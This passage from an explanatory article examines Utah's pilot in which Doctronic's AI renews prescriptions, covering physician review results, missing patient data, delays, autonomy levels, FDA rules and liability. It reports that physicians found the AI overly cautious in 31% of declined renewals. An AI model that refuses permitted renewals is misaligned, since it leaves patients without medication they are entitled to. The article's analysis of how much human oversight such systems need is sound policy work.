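The AI seems cautious. The physicians thought it was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more. That might well be an improvement, but the 91% figure would then apply to an older, stricter version.

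In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the roughly 600 renewals the AI completed, they make up about 2% of them. Even if none of 600 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1 in 200. Doctronic also may not hear about every patient who gets worse at home. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

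### What the service sees, and how long requests wait

Surescripts can show that another doctor has prescribed a new drug, but not much of what a clinician would find in the patient's EHR. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists kidney results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge summaries among the information Surescripts may lack. A hospital might have stopped a drug last week while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data.

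The service mostly relies on the patient for those facts. It can ask whether she has had her blood test, but she may not know the result. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, researchers from several universities and hospitals note that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. They add that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

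Many of these renewals would therefore be wrong from the start rather than stale, such as a June renewal that missed a kidney result from March.

There are no published figures for that wait. The agreement requires Doctronic to benchmark the time from request to pharmacy only in Phase 3, after physicians have stopped reviewing renewals before release. Without the same measurement from Phase 1, Utah won't be able to tell how much time it saved by removing the queue. The agreement also sets no deadline for the Phase 1 review and doesn't require a second Surescripts query just before release. A physician who approved a renewal three days after the patient's chat could therefore miss a prescription written in between.

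### The case for removing the queue

The patient may be the first person to know that she has started taking ibuprofen or noticed blood in her urine. If the AI sends the renewal to the pharmacy within minutes of receiving her answers, they have almost no time to go out of date. If the request waits over a weekend for a physician, her answers may go out of date, and she may run out of tablets.

Running out is probably the bigger problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Slow renewals cause only part of that. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug.

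The physician's review may also be less useful than it sounds. The Office points out that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewal requests without closely checking recent results. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, such as a 30-day supply, without the prescriber's authorization. It would be odd to hold the AI to a standard that existing services don't meet. But the Office concedes that there is little precise national data on how closely clinicians check renewals, and that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient in person.

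Staleness is a weaker argument than access for removing the queue. In the English general practice records, about 30% of patients had a change of medicine within three months. If that rate held steady, there would be a 0.8% chance of a change during a two-day wait and a 51% chance of a change during the six months since the patient's last appointment. Removing the queue addresses only the risk during the wait. Surescripts should show many of the earlier changes to medicines, but not changes in kidney function or blood pressure over the same six months.

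### The case for keeping a person

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued in April that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It called on the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

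The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the program already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. That defence is reasonable for Phase 1 but does not apply to Phase 3, when physicians will review at most one renewal in ten.

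Review after release can also come too late. Suppose a physician reviews a renewal a week after the patient collected the drug. An extra week of a statin the patient no longer needs will rarely matter, but the first few tablets of apixaban could seriously harm a patient with a bleeding ulcer.

Phase 3 protects individual patients even less. If physicians review 5% of renewals, they never see 95% of the wrong ones. The sample can still show whether the service is getting worse, but only slowly. With 1,000 renewals a month, 2% of them wrong, a 5% sample would contain one wrong renewal on average and none in 36% of months.

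The reviewer may not be the person who knows about a change, which weakens the case for keeping her. In Phase 1, she works for Doctronic, has probably never met the patient and judges the renewal on what the AI has gathered, so she could easily miss a fact it left out. She can ask for more information, as the reviewers did in about 9% of recommended renewals, though the second physician usually thought the request unnecessary. The patient's own doctor is more likely to know about the ulcer, but the service bypasses him in every phase.

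A pharmacist may know the patient too, and stays in the process after the physician leaves it. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, which the AI can't do.

For low-risk drugs, access to the patient's record would probably prevent more wrong renewals than a second reading of the same answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring either that access or a free telehealth appointment, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of them and record why they decline. The office worried that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. That is a real drawback, although many of them could have used the free appointment.

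### Conditions for the riskier medicines

The Office defended the pilot partly on the grounds that its list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposes blood test requirements for several drugs on the list. For apixaban, rivaroxaban (another anticoagulant) and clopidogrel (which stops platelets clumping), it proposes the following:

- Before each refill, the AI asks about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new interacting drugs such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned invasive procedures. Any "yes" sends the case to a physician.
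- The first refill lasts 30 days, and the patient sees a physician at about day 90 and has a physician review twice a year after that.
- The service releases a refill only if current laboratory results are on file.

This policy is a condition check, and it covers planned procedures, the condition missing from the enoxaparin example. But the patient supplies most of the answers, so the check catches a planned procedure only if she knows about it and mentions it. The Office also doesn't define "current" for these laboratory results. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb potassium and sodium levels, it is more specific and asks for a blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill.

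The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. By July the state had removed a drug of that kind, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### What the rules ask of an approval

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples for medication orders.

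| Level | Name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0 | Informational support | Software shows the latest kidney result |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software suggests a lower dose, and the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | An agent drafts the order, and a doctor approves it before release |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | AI renews listed medicines within set limits, with no approval for each one |
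| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | AI adjusts a patient's treatment over time |

The level depends on the workflow as well as the software, so Doctronic's service would be at A2 in Phase 1 and at A3 from Phase 2, even if its code stayed the same.

At A2, a clinician has to give "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before release. The doctor who approved enoxaparin at 13:00 gave explicit, case-specific authorization, but it is hard to call it informed because she hadn't seen the new kidney result or the heparin. Liu and Liu also want software to withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions supporting it fail, which amounts to a condition check at execution. Their abstract sets no time limit on an approval. Their paper is a viewpoint, so no hospital has to follow it.

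The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. US law exempts certain decision support software if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition does little to address stale proposals because it concerns whether the clinician can see the reasons, not how old they are.

The FDA updated its guidance on decision support in January 2026. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), an article for the EHR Association, a trade group of health record vendors, counts that guidance among the rules still catching up with software that acts instead of advising. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press in July that the agency hadn't authorized any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. They regard the service as medical practice,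 which states regulate.

Roberts and Kowalczyk recommend that hospitals attach preconditions and escalation triggers to each action an agent can take, and keep a record from which someone can reconstruct the agent's steps. A hospital could require a kidney result less than 24 hours old as a precondition for enoxaparin, but they leave the time limit to whoever writes the rule. Utah's proposals for anticoagulants and chlorthalidone are more concrete than any of the national or academic frameworks here because they specify which facts must be on file before release, but even they don't specify how long a physician's approval remains valid.

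### Who answers for a stale order

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026), so the doctor who approved the enoxaparin would be the obvious person to blame. A lawyer might also ask why the hospital's software showed her six-hour-old facts without a warning, but it's uncertain how a court would divide the responsibility.

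Responsibility is much less clear once no physician approves each renewal. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't settled whether the company behind the AI takes on the doctor's responsibility, mostly because no one has brought them the question. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring the service and preserves patients' right to sue. But Utah also promises that its licensing authority won't discipline a physician who is only the named prescriber, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who made no decision about it.

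Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement and should carry the corresponding duties.

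A patient would also need evidence of what information the AI had and when. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point, which should show whether a newer prescription was in Surescripts when the AI checked. But the agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The patient might have to bring a legal claim just to find out whether the facts changed before or after the renewal.
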